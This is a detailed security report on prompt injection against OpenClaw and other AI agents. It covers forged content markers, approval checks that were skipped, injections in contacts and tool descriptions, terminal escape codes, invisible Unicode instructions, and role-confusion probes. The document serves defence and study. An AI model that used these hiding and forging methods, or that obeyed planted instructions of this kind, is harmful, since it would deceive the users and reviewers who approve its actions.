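A detector can block an attack only if a match triggers a restriction, such as withholding the text or disabling the exec tool for the rest of the run. If OpenClaw only logs the match, the model still receives the suspicious text and can act on it within seconds, while a person might not read the log until the next morning, if at all. The problem is worse for scheduled runs, which may take place while the user is asleep.

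Logs can still help an owner work out afterwards what an agent did and which message triggered it. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) advises people to review their sandbox logs regularly, because planted instructions tend to act when nobody is watching. The detector would not have logged Moltbook posts, however, because it never examined shell output.

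The developers had some reason not to block every match. A list of phrases will flag a newsletter about prompt injection as well as a real attack, and an attacker can evade it by rewording the request. Logging may be the best use for such a list, as long as nobody treats it as protection.

### A strict default that OpenClaw did not enforce

Command approval, the fourth layer, controls which shell commands the agent may run. The default values in the code were strict, but OpenClaw did not enforce them in its default configuration. They blocked commands in general, had OpenClaw ask the user about any that were not on an approved list, and refused those the user did not answer. A short list of safe programs contained nine simple text utilities but not the download program that Moltbook relied on. Under these values, OpenClaw should have stopped an agent from using Moltbook until its owner agreed.

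Commands skipped the approval check because OpenClaw assumed they would run in a sandbox, but sandboxing was off by default, so they ran directly on the user's machine. OpenClaw's documentation from February 19, 2026 describes approvals as a guardrail for a sandboxed agent that needs to run a command on the real computer. A command that stays inside the sandbox needs approval less, because the sandbox limits the damage.

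The developers had disclosed this in a note warning users that, with sandboxing off, commands ran on the host computer without approval. Someone who looked only at the default values would have believed the opposite. OpenClaw's *Exec*, a later change to the code and its documentation, replaced the note.

This explains why McCauley and colleagues wrote that OpenClaw never requests approval, while Mint Security describes an approval system with 1,542 lines of code in its main file. HiddenLayer's testers used OpenClaw with its default settings and saw no approval prompt. Testers who only observe the program's behavior can't distinguish a check that it skips from one that doesn't exist. An auditor reading the code could make the opposite mistake by stopping at the default values and reporting that OpenClaw blocks unknown commands. Mint Security avoided this by tracing a command through the code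 to the point where it runs.

The two reviews also lead to different fixes. McCauley and colleagues advise developers to require approval before tools run, which seems to require a new feature. Mint Security asks OpenClaw to apply its existing check whenever no sandbox is running. HiddenLayer does not name the version it tested, so the reviewers may have looked at slightly different code.

Even if enforced, the check would have covered only shell commands. Mint Security points out that planted text could still ask the agent to read private files and send them out with its other tools. An operator who turned the check on would also have had to either allow the download program, which can contact any address, or give up Moltbook.

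OpenClaw's developers fixed the mismatch in stages. After the change in *Exec*, a command fails if the user has asked for a sandbox and none is running, which engineers call failing closed. If the user has expressed no preference and no sandbox is running, OpenClaw treats the command as one for the real computer, where the approval check applies. The developers had to add explicit permission to some of their automated tests, which suggests that the strict default had started to block commands.

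By version 2026.5.7, OpenClaw's documentation described running commands without approval as the default on the host computer, and this was still the stated default in November 2026. The stated default now matches what the program does, so the settings will no longer mislead users who read them. But a default installation still runs commands without asking, which worried both groups of reviewers. Mint Security's proposal would have kept the strict default and enforced it.

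When the security firm Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw, it also found checks that miss the action they are meant to control, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026).

### What the auditors read and what they ran

Mint Security's findings come from reading OpenClaw's public source code. The auditors give file names and often line numbers, so anyone can check their claims. They report no live tests, such as connecting an agent to Moltbook, planting a post there and measuring how the model responded. The hostile posts in the article are illustrations.

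Reading the source code shows which inputs OpenClaw wraps, because the code either calls the wrapper or does not. Whether a hostile post would take control of an agent depends on the model, which the auditors did not test. HiddenLayer's demonstration makes a takeover plausible, since a model with the same tools followed instructions on a web page.

It is also uncertain how much the missing wrapper mattered. Adaptive attacks often get past delimiters, so a skilled attacker might have succeeded even with the wrapper in place. The wrapper would probably have stopped some of the cruder posts, which may well be the majority on an open network.

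Mint Security argues that the problem extends to any skill that fetches outside text by shell command. ClawHub, the public repository of skills, listed 6,461 skills on February 14, but the auditors did not count how many work this way. OpenClaw scans skills for suspicious code when a user installs them, but that would not help here because a harmless skill file can later fetch harmful posts.

### Labelling text by tool or by origin

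The auditors recommend that people who want to keep using Moltbook do so through a separate agent with minimal permissions and a working sandbox. This is probably their most useful advice, although it does not prevent the attack. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* warns that planted instructions can still make a sandboxed agent misuse whatever it has access to. The auditors also suggest rewriting the Moltbook skill to use the web fetch tool, which would put the posts inside the wrapper but leave every other skill unchanged.

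Mint Security's main proposal is to wrap shell output whenever a command makes a network request, and it names several download programs as examples. A rule based on program names would miss text downloaded by scripts, package managers and version-control tools. An agent can also save a page to disk with one command and open it later with its file reader, which is not among the inputs the auditors found wrapped. OpenClaw could wrap all shell output instead, but the warning about outside content would then also appear on the agent's own test results and file listings, and might have little effect when the text did come from outside.

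OpenClaw labels text by the tool that delivers it, but the danger depends on who wrote it. Some conventional security tools attach a label to the data itself and keep it on every copy, which is much harder to do with a language model. When an agent reads a stranger's post and writes a summary into its memory file, the framework can't identify which parts of the summary came from the stranger. It can either treat the whole file as untrusted, in which case the label would soon cover most of the agent's information, or drop the label.

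## How OpenClaw repaired its content filter

OpenClaw's developers kept the external-content wrapper and repaired it piece by piece in the spring of 2026. Most repairs stopped the forgery that prompted them, but several missed a similar forgery, and one repair made a new forgery possible.

### Folding lookalike characters

HiddenLayer's near copies differed from the real marker by a character or an extra word. A forged marker can also look the same as the real one, because Unicode, the standard character set for the world's writing systems, has many characters that resemble ordinary letters or brackets.

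There are too many possible spellings for the filter to list. OpenClaw's opening marker contains 24 letters. If each had only two lookalikes, there would be three choices at each position and 3²⁴ spellings, or about 282 billion. The usual solution is normalisation, or folding, in which the program converts every lookalike into the plain character and then searches the result. The marker uses only 12 different letters, so a table of 24 lookalikes would reduce all 282 billion spellings to one.

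Folding only works for characters in the table. OpenClaw's table covered full-width letters and six pairs of lookalike angle brackets. OpenClaw then accepted a volunteer's change that added seven more pairs, and a later change added one that the volunteer had missed. The table still included no lookalike letters other than the full-width ones, so Mint Security's objection about other families of lookalikes remained valid.

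### Spaces and invisible characters

The words in OpenClaw's marker are joined by underscores, and the filter missed copies that had spaces or tabs instead. In March 2026, OpenClaw's *fix(security): harden replaceMarkers() to catch space/underscore boundary marker variants* made the filter match any run of spaces, tabs, line breaks or underscores between the words. According to a comment in the code, models "may still parse" these variants "as trusted boundary markers".

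This comment points to the main difficulty with filtering text for a language model, which is that no published standard defines which strings the model will treat as boundary markers. Browsers do follow a published standard, so someone writing a filter for web pages can look up which strings count as tags. OpenClaw's developers have to guess which near copies of a marker might work, or wait for someone to find one that does.

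Unicode has several characters with no width, which control how neighbouring letters join or where a line may break. If an attacker puts one inside a marker, the marker looks the same on screen but no longer matches the filter's pattern. OpenClaw next changed the filter to remove six of these characters before searching, including the soft hyphen, which shows where a long word may be split.

### Replacements in the wrong place

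According to Wu Long's *Invisible Characters, Visible Damage*, the repair for invisible characters introduced a new fault. The filter searched a folded copy of the text, noted where it found forged markers, and replaced the characters at those positions in the original. This worked as long as folding only swapped one character for another, because both versions had the same length. After the repair, folding also removed invisible characters, so the copy could be shorter than the original and the positions no longer matched.

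Suppose a page begins with 500 invisible characters followed by a forged marker of 32 characters. In the folded copy, the marker occupies positions 1 to 32. The filter therefore replaces the first 32 characters of the original, all of them invisible, and leaves the forged marker at positions 501 to 532. The model receives the marker intact, along with a placeholder that marks it as removed.

The automated tests that OpenClaw added with the repair did not catch this. They put only two or three invisible characters in each marker, so the replacement was off by a few characters and still destroyed the marker. The tests showed that the filter recognised a split marker but did not check that it replaced exactly the right text. Wu Long recommends testing with large amounts of padding as well as the forged marker itself.

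Wu Long also proposes passing the folded text to the model, so that the filter checks and delivers the same version. OpenClaw's developers instead made the filter record where each character in the folded copy came from in the original, so that it can replace the right section. This takes more code but leaves the rest of the document unchanged.

OpenSkyNet, a project derived from OpenClaw, has an older copy of the filter in *external-content.ts* with another gap. The older filter checked the body of an email for forged markers but not the sender's name or the subject line, although OpenClaw placed all three inside the wrapper. A stranger could therefore forge a marker in the subject line without using lookalike characters. OpenClaw's later code also checks the sender and subject, and replaces line breaks in them with spaces.

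### What a random identifier prevents

The markers that HiddenLayer's testers examined in early February were fixed strings. OpenClaw has since added a random identifier to each pair, made of eight random bytes written as 16 characters. It generates a new identifier each time it wraps a piece of text. The identifier has 2⁶⁴ possible values, so an attacker who put a million guesses in a web page would have about a one in 18 trillion chance of including the right one.

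Learning the identifiers of earlier blocks would not help an attacker either, because OpenClaw generates each identifier after the page has arrived, when the attacker can no longer change the text. It is therefore practically impossible to forge the closing marker exactly.

But an attacker may not need an exact forgery. A language model reads the block, and no code makes it check that the opening and closing identifiers match, as a program could. OpenClaw's warning about outside content doesn't mention the identifier or include an instruction to ignore markers without it. The model may still ignore those markers, or it may treat any convincing closing marker as the end of the block. This is presumably why the filter still removes forged markers regardless of their identifier.

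Some outside text also reaches the model without the full warning. OpenSkyNet's copy of the code adds the warning to pages from the web fetch tool but not to web search results, which get only the markers and a line naming the source. OpenClaw's documentation describes the same treatment for text extracted from attached documents. In these cases, the model has only the markers' wording to indicate what they mean.

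A random identifier does not stop instructions inside the block or a paraphrase of the marker, such as an ordinary sentence saying that the outside text is over. A folding table cannot catch paraphrases either, because they share no spelling with the marker.

### A folder name in the system prompt

The filter can only clean text that OpenClaw passes to it, and some text written by strangers reached the prompt by other routes. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026) describes one such route. To tell the model which folder it was working in, OpenClaw copied the folder's full path into the system prompt unchanged.

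Linux and macOS allow line breaks in folder names. Any text after the break starts a new line in the system prompt and can look like another developer instruction. The advisory also mentions invisible characters and characters that change text direction. An attacker would first have to get OpenClaw to run in a folder with a hostile name, for instance by including one in a code repository that the user downloads.

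The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10 and lists all versions before 2026.2.15 as vulnerable. GCVE's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026), another record of the flaw, links to OpenClaw's own advisory and to the repair. OpenClaw now removes control characters (including terminal control codes), invisible formatting characters and line separators from the path before putting it in any prompt.

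Wrapping the folder path in a warning to distrust it would make little sense, because the agent needs the path to do its work. Removing the characters is a better repair because a path has a narrow purpose and rarely needs them. A web page can serve many purposes and is more likely to need them, so OpenClaw cannot clean it as strictly.

### Outside events in the trusted channel

OpenClaw also passes notices to the model as system events, with a label that marks them as coming from the framework. Three advisories from April 2026 concern outside text that received this label.

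GitLab's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026) covers wake hooks, which let another service wake the agent by sending it a message. OpenClaw authenticated the service, then presented its message as a trusted system event. But authentication only establishes who delivered a message, so a calendar service with valid credentials could pass on an invitation written by a stranger.

GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) describes a flaw in how OpenClaw handled output from background tasks. OpenClaw already had a rule that lowered the trust level of such output, but did not apply it when a background command finished on the local machine. Text printed by the command could then influence the agent's later turns with the authority of a system event. Version 2026.4.8 fixed both this flaw and the one in wake hooks, which GitLab rates 7.8 out of 10.

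On April 17, nine days after the date in the earlier repair's version number, GitLab's *GHSA-7g8c-cfr3-vqqr* (2026) reported a third case, in which hooks that start an agent could turn unsanitised outside input into trusted system events. The developers had closed two routes into the trusted channel but missed this one.

These flaws are worse than a missing wrapper, because unwrapped shell output still reaches the model as a tool result, while a promoted event arrives labeled as trusted. Even a perfect marker filter would not have helped, since the framework supplies a genuine marker and the attacker has no need to forge one.

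Model providers offer only a few roles, which makes consistent labelling harder. According to OpenClaw's *Technical reference*, a message from another of the user's agent sessions keeps the user role because the providers' interfaces require it. OpenClaw labels the message in text as not coming from the user. The model therefore receives two conflicting signals about the source, and only the plain text label is correct.

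### Contact names, vCards and location labels

Messaging apps can send objects other than plain text and pictures. *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*, a study by the security company Imperva, tested whether instructions hidden in these objects could take over an OpenClaw agent. The testers used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was a Google preview model at the time, and tried to make the agent download and run a script. The script only created an empty file, which was enough to show that it had run.

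In the first test, the model did not follow an instruction written in an image in a colour close to the background. It then followed similar instructions placed in the name of a shared contact, in the name field of a vCard (a standard file for contact details) and in the label of a shared location.

In each case, the victim forwarded the object to their own assistant, perhaps to ask about a business. WhatsApp showed only the beginning of a long contact name, so the victim had no reason to suspect that an instruction followed.

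Imperva suggests that the model resisted the image because developers have trained models against that well-known attack, while contacts and locations are less familiar. This is possible, but the test does not establish it, and the model may simply have been unable to read the faint text. The successful attacks also had another advantage, because OpenClaw inserted the text of the contacts and locations directly into the user's own message. Imperva does not give the number of attempts, so the results show that the attacks can work but not how often.

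OpenClaw wrote each contact as an entry between angle brackets, with the name first and the number after it. If the name itself contained an angle bracket, the entry appeared to end early, and the rest of the name looked like text the user had typed. The model could not reliably tell the difference, because it would have received the same text if the user had typed it.

SQL injection works the same way. The standard fix is to send the data to the database separately from the command, so that no character in the data can change the command.

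OpenClaw took a similar approach in version 2026.4.23, which moved free text from contacts, vCards and locations out of the message and into a separate block of untrusted metadata, according to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The block uses JSON, a common format for structured data. JSON puts a backslash before any quotation mark inside a value and writes line breaks as codes, so neither character can end the field early when it appears in a contact name.

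A model can still act on an instruction in a field that is correctly marked as data because, unlike an ordinary program reading the block, it does not have to follow the rules of JSON. The release notes describe the change as "limiting" hidden injections, which seems accurate. Imperva reports that OpenClaw shipped the repair but gives no results for the same attacks after the change.

The same release moved the names of group chats and their participants out of the system prompt. OpenClaw's *Prompt Injection Fix* had made a similar repair in early February by separating chat channel metadata from the system prompt. Group names are much the same kind of text, but they stayed in the more trusted system prompt until April.

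Other assistants probably have the same problem. Imperva saw similar patterns in several of them and points out that there is no standard for converting a contact or location into text for a model. Each developer therefore invents a format and may choose delimiters that a stranger can type.

### Control tokens on self-hosted servers

OpenClaw's filter now also strips written-out control tokens. According to OpenClaw, it removes those used by Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and gpt-oss models from both the wrapped text and its metadata.

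The repair mainly protects people who run a model on their own server. OpenAI and Anthropic already clean incoming requests, but some self-hosted servers still make the encoding mistake that Karpathy warned about, so a web page could start a new system or assistant turn. The server's tokenizer handles the encoding, so OpenClaw cannot correct it and instead removes the dangerous strings before the text reaches the server.

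Besides faking roles, attackers can use control tokens to interfere with the server that runs the model. *Token Injection* (2025), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, covers these attacks. In the talk's abstract, reposted as *Black Hat Europe 2025 Token Injection* (2026), the speakers report that a single prompt made up of such tokens could crash the server, and that others could interrupt a chat or contaminate its context. They tested several widely used servers, including vLLM, SGLang and Ollama, and the attack did not require a login. If an agent passes a web page to one of these servers, a stranger could use the page to deliver such a prompt.

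The filter removes only the tokens on its list. A new model family may use different markers, which will get through until someone adds them. The wrapper does the stripping, so text that bypasses it keeps its control tokens. OpenClaw recommends choosing server settings that split or escape these tokens, where such settings are available. This is the better repair because the server can identify exactly which tokens its own model reserves.

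According to the documentation, stripping "closes one specific tokenizer-layer bypass" but does not replace sandboxing, command approval or restrictions on who may message the agent.

### Damage to legitimate text

Each addition to the filter increases the risk of altering text that has nothing to do with an attack. Many of the characters that OpenClaw folds or ignores when it searches for markers have everyday uses:

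| Character | Ordinary use |
|---|---|
| Double angle quotation marks | Quotations in French and Russian |
| Double angle brackets | Titles of books and films in Chinese |
| Full-width letters | Latin letters in East Asian typesetting |
| Zero-width non-joiner | Correct spelling of many Persian words |
| Zero-width joiner | Letter forms in several Indian scripts, and combined emoji |
| Soft hyphen | Line breaks in long words, for instance in German |

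OpenClaw avoids most of this damage because it folds only the copy it searches, so a French article keeps its quotation marks and a Persian one keeps its spelling. Wu Long's simpler repair would have delivered the folded text whenever the filter found a forged marker. In Persian, leaving out a non-joiner can change how a word looks and reads, contrary to Wu Long's argument that invisible characters carry no meaning.

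The repair for folder names is less careful because it removes invisible characters from the path itself. If a Persian-speaking user had a folder whose name contained a non-joiner, OpenClaw would give the model a slightly different name, and the agent might fail to find the folder. This will affect few people and is probably justified because it keeps line breaks out of the system prompt, but the problem would be hard to diagnose because the two names can look almost the same.

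The filter causes more trouble for code and documentation, because they often have to contain the exact strings it removes. *Disallowed special token found*, the forum thread about teaching material, describes a tool that refused such files altogether. Removing only the offending strings lets the agent read the rest, but it can corrupt the file if the agent then saves what it read. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* (2026), a set of repaired prompt formats for Qwen models, had a related problem. It replaced certain tags wherever they appeared, and had to restrict the replacement to avoid corrupting users' code.

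According to OpenClaw's documentation, the stripping also applies to files that the agent reads. If a developer asked the agent to correct a spelling mistake in a Qwen chat template, the agent would see the template without its control tokens. If it then wrote the whole file back, the template would no longer mark where each turn begins and ends. OpenClaw could exempt the user's local files, but those can include a repository downloaded from a stranger.

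## Terminal escape codes and invisible characters

OpenClaw's filter cleans text before it reaches the model, but an attacker can also use terminal escape codes and invisible characters to hide text from the person supervising an agent. The model still receives the hidden text, so a person who reviews a tool or approves a command may agree to something they have not seen.

### Why a terminal obeys the text it displays

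ANSI escape codes are short strings that a terminal treats as commands instead of displaying. Most consist of an invisible escape character, a bracket, some numbers and a final character that selects the operation. Programs use them to colour error messages or redraw progress bars. The codes date from the 1970s, when a terminal was a separate machine with a keyboard and a screen, and text and commands reached it over the same line.

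Terminals still work this way, so they have the weakness that Hines and colleagues describe in early telephone networks. A terminal cannot distinguish between a code from the agent's developers and one from a web page the agent has just read, so it executes both.

Escape codes can hide text from a user by making the terminal move the cursor or clear the screen. A model receives the codes as ordinary characters and doesn't carry them out, so it can still read the hidden text.

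### Escape codes in model output

The security researcher Johann Rehberger combined escape codes with prompt injection in 2024. *Terminal DiLLMa*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, builds on Leon Derczynski's discovery that language models can output escape codes. Rehberger wrote a small command-line program that sent a file to a preview version of GPT-4o and printed the answer. When the file contained planted instructions, the answer included codes that made the terminal beep and show flashing text.

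Other tests had more harmful results. The model produced a clickable link whose address contained data from the prompt. It also put text in the user's clipboard, and certain terminals would run that text as a command when the user pasted it. In Apple's Terminal, an escape code could trigger a lookup of an internet address and leak data from the prompt without the user clicking anything.

Getting a model to produce an escape character sometimes took several tries. Late in the testing, Rehberger found that models can also read the codes, so an attacker can put them in a document and ask the model to repeat them.

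### Trail of Bits' test of Claude Code

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* defines as an open standard for connecting AI applications to data sources and tools. An MCP server offers the tools and sends the agent a description of each one. The agent's software puts these descriptions into the prompt, so a malicious server can give the model instructions before the model has called any tool, even if the user must approve each call.

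In April 2025, Trail of Bits tested version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* reports that Claude Code did not filter escape codes from tool descriptions or output. In the main example, a tool returned notes about the user's computers. One sentence, in white text on a white background, gave the address of a server for downloading Python packages. The user could not see it, but the model recommended that server when answering a question. An attacker who controlled the server could deliver malicious code to anyone who followed the advice.

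Many programmers use a dark background, on which white text is easy to read, so this version of the attack would often fail. The testers also described methods that do not depend on colour. An escape code can move the cursor back so that a harmless message, such as the result of a security scan, overwrites an instruction. Another can clear the screen, and a few blank lines then make it look as if the window had scrolled normally. A link can also display one address and lead to another.

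Trail of Bits does not report a reply from Anthropic. Anthropic has since fixed a related bug that let tabs or invisible Unicode characters hide part of a command from the approval dialog, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (2026). The fix came in August 2026, sixteen months after the test. It concerns shell commands, so it does not show whether a tool description could still deceive a Claude Code user.

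### A wrapper around the server

Trail of Bits later built mcp-context-protector, a defensive wrapper that sits between an agent and an MCP server and checks each message. The company's *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) announced a test version that July. The wrapper uses MCP to communicate with both the agent and the server, so developers do not have to change either.

When a user adds a server, the wrapper blocks all its tools and withholds their descriptions from the model. The user reads the server's instructions and the descriptions of its tools and parameters in a separate command-line program, and the wrapper saves the version they approve. If the server later changes a tool, the wrapper blocks that tool until the user approves the new version. If the server's instructions change, the wrapper blocks the whole server. An optional injection classifier scans tool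 output and holds back suspicious responses until the user releases them.

The wrapper can replace every escape character with the letters ESC, which disables the code and shows the user where it was. This replacement is optional for ordinary output but automatic when a user reviews a server.

Trail of Bits acknowledges that people may stop reading carefully if a server changes often, and suggests that organisations with such servers have security engineers review the changes centrally. The wrapper also has no access to the full conversation, so it cannot determine whether a tool call fits the user's request.

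### A partial filter in OpenClaw

OSV's *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in OpenClaw that let tool titles carry escape codes into approval prompts and permission logs. The developers fixed it in March 2026. A malicious title could overwrite the real request with a harmless one, leading the user to approve a command that was no longer on the screen. Opening the log in a terminal later could trigger the codes again.

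OpenClaw already stripped some escape codes, but according to *GHSA-4HMJ-39M8-JWC7*, a summary of the flaw by CVE Reports (2026), it missed those that move the cursor. The repair covers all codes that begin with the escape character and a left square bracket, including those for colours, cursor movement and erasing. According to CVE Reports, it also covers the family of codes that terminals use for functions such as window titles and links. OpenClaw now cleans each title at its source, before the title reaches a prompt or a log.

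The advisory rates the flaw as medium, at 5.3 out of 10, based on only a slight loss of integrity. CVE Reports says an attacker could run arbitrary commands, which seems a better guide to the risk for users who rely on the approval prompt to stop dangerous commands.

The flaw affects versions 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24. The records differ on which version first contained the fix. OSV lists both 2026.3.25 and 2026.3.28, while CVE Reports lists 2026.3.26. The safest choice is 2026.3.28 or later.

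### Why lists of bad codes miss some

A pattern for escape codes has to cover every form that a terminal accepts. The standard allows a code to end in any character from @ to ~, according to the documentation of a Go programming language package on pkg.go.dev. Many developers assume that the last character is a letter, but only 52 of these 63 characters are letters, so a pattern that looks for a letter can miss codes with the other 11 endings.

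Trail of Bits recommends replacing every escape character because, it says, all the codes modern terminals recognise begin with one. This is much simpler than listing codes, but it may not catch everything. Another terminal program, documented in Docs.rs' *atomcode-tuix 4.23.1*, also removes single characters that can stand in for the escape character and bracket. Rehberger also tested the backspace character, which can remove text from the screen without an escape character.

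A parser is safer than a list of bad patterns because it reads the text by the same grammar as the terminal. It can find the end of a code without knowing what the code does, so a developer can have it discard everything except a few approved operations. An allowlist is simpler and lets through only printable characters and line breaks. Without the escape character, the rest of a code is ordinary text, such as a bracket and some digits. Unlike a list of bad patterns, both methods disable unfamiliar codes by default.

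CVE Reports advises developers to use a maintained library instead of writing their own pattern. The library it names, strip-ansi, also uses a pattern, but many projects depend on it, so someone is more likely to notice and fix a mistake.

Filtering with an allowlist removes legitimate formatting. Error messages lose their colours, and progress bars may print a new line for every step. If the allowlist contains only basic English characters, it also removes accented letters and Chinese file names.

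Some programs keep colour codes as a compromise. The atomcode-tuix documentation calls them "purely cosmetic" because they cannot move the cursor or reach the clipboard, and allows them in the program's own trusted output. They are riskier in untrusted text, where Trail of Bits was able to hide its sentence with only a colour code.

### Invisible text in skills and tool descriptions

Unicode's Tags block has 128 positions that correspond to the basic English characters and a few control codes. Unicode introduced the block to mark a text's language and later deprecated that use. Screens normally don't show these characters, so a whole sentence written in them takes up no visible space.

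Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* describes a February 2026 test in which Rehberger added an invisible instruction to a skill file on security practices from OpenAI's collection. Claude Code followed the instruction, printing a set phrase and running a command that downloaded a script. Automatic approval of shell commands was on, so the user had no chance to refuse.

When Rehberger repeated the test on February 10, Claude Code consistently detected the hidden text and refused. Anthropic's web assistant, claude.ai, did not have the same protection for skills. Rehberger also scanned the public skill collections of OpenClaw and OpenAI and found mostly ordinary emoji, with no sign of hidden instructions.

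Attackers can hide instructions using only ordinary characters. *When Skills Lie* (2026) describes instructions placed in HTML comments, which document viewers do not display. A reviewer who reads the formatted skill misses them, but they remain in the raw file that the model reads.

Rashidi (2026) shows in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* that MCP tool descriptions have the same problem. Rashidi built a malicious MCP server and tried eight ways of passing instructions to an agent, including through descriptions, default settings and error messages. With all eight, the text reached the point where the agent's software would add it to the prompt.

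Rashidi then tested the text against a keyword filter and a simulated human review. The filter flagged text that contained both a commanding phrase and a sensitive word, such as "password". It missed four of the eight techniques and flagged none of 25 ordinary tool descriptions. Only the text in tag characters got past both defences. The results were the same with three server libraries, although two of them come from the same software kit.

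This study simulated human review with a program that removed invisible characters and checked whether the instruction remained, so text written in tag characters was bound to pass. The study demonstrates how the attack works on a screen that omits these characters, but it does not measure how many real agents have such a screen. Rashidi also did not run a model, so the results do not show whether one would follow the instruction.

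### How often models follow invisible text

Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, tested five models on 30 trivia questions, each containing an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Graves hid the instructions either in Unicode tag characters or in a code that spells each letter with eight zero-width characters, and tested the models with and without a tool for running Python. The study covers 8,308 answers.

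| Model | Followed hidden text without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

Tools made such a difference because the models could write a short program to decode the text. Agents can often do the same, since many have a command line. How often models followed the hidden instructions also depended on the encoding. With tools and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction encoded in Unicode tag characters. GPT-5.2 followed almost none of those, but it followed about 70% of the instructions encoded in zero-width characters.

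These rates are much higher than most attackers could expect, because three of the four test conditions included hints in the system prompt, which an attacker who controls only a web page cannot change. All three hints disclosed that hidden text was present, and two also included instructions for decoding it. Without hints, the models followed at most 1.1% of the instructions when they had no tools and at most 11% when they did.

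Rehberger's skill worked without such an explanation. Skill files normally contain instructions, so a model may be more likely to follow hidden ones there, though Rehberger gives no success rate.

### What removing invisible characters damages

The simplest defence is to delete every invisible character, but many of them have ordinary uses. The firefighter emoji consists of a person and a fire engine with a zero-width joiner between them, and without the joiner they appear as two separate pictures. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales use tag characters, and a filter that removes those characters turns each one into a plain black flag.

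In Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka, the usual spelling of "Sri" contains a zero-width joiner, so deleting all such joiners would misspell the country's name.

Graves recommends targeting the patterns that carry hidden messages instead of whole classes of characters. Length is a useful clue because a 12-character message takes 96 invisible characters in the experiment's zero-width code, while an emoji or a word needs only a few. Rehberger's scanner likewise raises an alarm for more than ten tag characters in a row, or for more than 100 scattered through a file. The Scottish flag emoji has six, so it passes, but a very short hidden word would too.

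### Cleaning for the screen and for the model

The screen should show the user everything the model will receive. Rashidi calls this a "byte-faithful" view, and suggests that software either display a placeholder for each invisible character or refuse the text. Deleting the characters only from the screen would not help, because the user could not see them anyway and the model would still receive them. The announcement of mcp-context-protector describes placeholders only for escape characters. Text written in Unicode tag characters contains no escape characters, so if that description is complete, a user could still approve a tool with a hidden sentence in it.

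Cleaning the model's input can remove clutter as well as hidden text. Releasebot's *Anthropic Release Notes* lists a fix for colour codes that appeared in the information Claude receives about a code repository. Such a fix would not have stopped the attack with white text, because the model reads the hidden sentence whether or not a colour code surrounds it.

A model can produce escape codes itself, so a framework has to clean text just before printing it, even if it has already cleaned the model's input. Embrace The Red recommends doing this by default with caret notation, which writes each control character as visible symbols, and letting users turn on raw codes if they need them.

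A tool title does not need escape codes, so the user and the model can receive the same cleaned version. A source file, however, may need its invisible characters, so the agent must receive and save them unchanged while the user sees placeholders.

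## An experiment on how models recognise who is speaking

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, which Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, found that models rely heavily on writing style to work out who wrote a piece of text. A command in a web page can pass for the user's own because it sounds like a user, even when the framework has correctly labelled the page as tool output. This is role confusion, in which a model treats text as coming from a more trusted source than the one on its label. A filter like OpenClaw's is not enough to prevent it, because the filter can only remove strings.

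Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, compare how models recognise who is speaking to guessing a stranger's profession from their clothes and speech instead of checking their ID. The guess is usually right because the style of a text matches its label in ordinary conversations, but an attacker can write text whose style doesn't match its label.

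### How a role probe works

A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it updates at each layer. The hidden state reflects both the token and the surrounding text. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict one property from hidden states, in this case the speaker's role.

To isolate the effect of the role tags, the researchers trained the probe on neutral text from the web. In real conversations, user messages tend to sound like questions, so the probe could do well just by recognising questions. For each model, the researchers took 250 passages and put a copy of each in the tags for each of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They added random filler where needed so that the probe could not infer a passage's role from its position.

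They ran these 1,250 sequences through the model, left out the hidden states of the tags themselves, and trained a linear classifier on the rest. For a token with hidden state h, the classifier gives each role r a probability:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

Training sets the weights w and the offset b for each role, and the sum runs over all the roles s. P(reasoning | h) is the token's reasoning score, and P(user | h) is its user score. The scores for all roles add up to 100%, so a reasoning score of 85% means that the hidden state resembles those of text in reasoning tags much more than those of text in any other tags, not that the model is 85% confident.

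The training text had no real speaker, so the researchers accepted a probe only if it could also identify the roles in real conversations.

### Style against tags

The main demonstration used a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. The researchers measured the average reasoning score of the model's own reasoning text under three conditions.

| Tags around the text | Reasoning score |
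|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around the whole conversation | 85% |

With correct tags, the user's messages and the model's answers had reasoning scores of only 3% and 5%, so the probe separated the roles well. Removing the tags barely changed the result, even though the probe had learned only the effect of tags. Something about the way the reasoning was written must have affected the hidden states in the same way as the tags. When the tags contradicted the style, the scores matched the style, and the reasoning text had a user score of only 2%.

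This experiment used a single conversation with gpt-oss-20b, which Ye and colleagues note separates all the roles unusually cleanly. They also note that a linear probe can pick out reasoning in fewer models than it can user and assistant text. But a broader test had similar results. The researchers placed user messages from 200 conversations in tool tags, as happens when a web page contains a command. In four open models, the messages still had user scores of 76% to 88%, and their tool scores never exceeded 20%. The user scores were about 3 to 12 percentage points lower than with the correct tags.

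Position mattered too, at least for system messages in gpt-oss-20b. Untagged text at the start of the prompt had a system score of nearly 100%, while a correctly tagged system message that began at the 100th token scored about 5%. Developers whose framework adds a safety rule partway through a prompt may therefore get less benefit from the system role than they expect.

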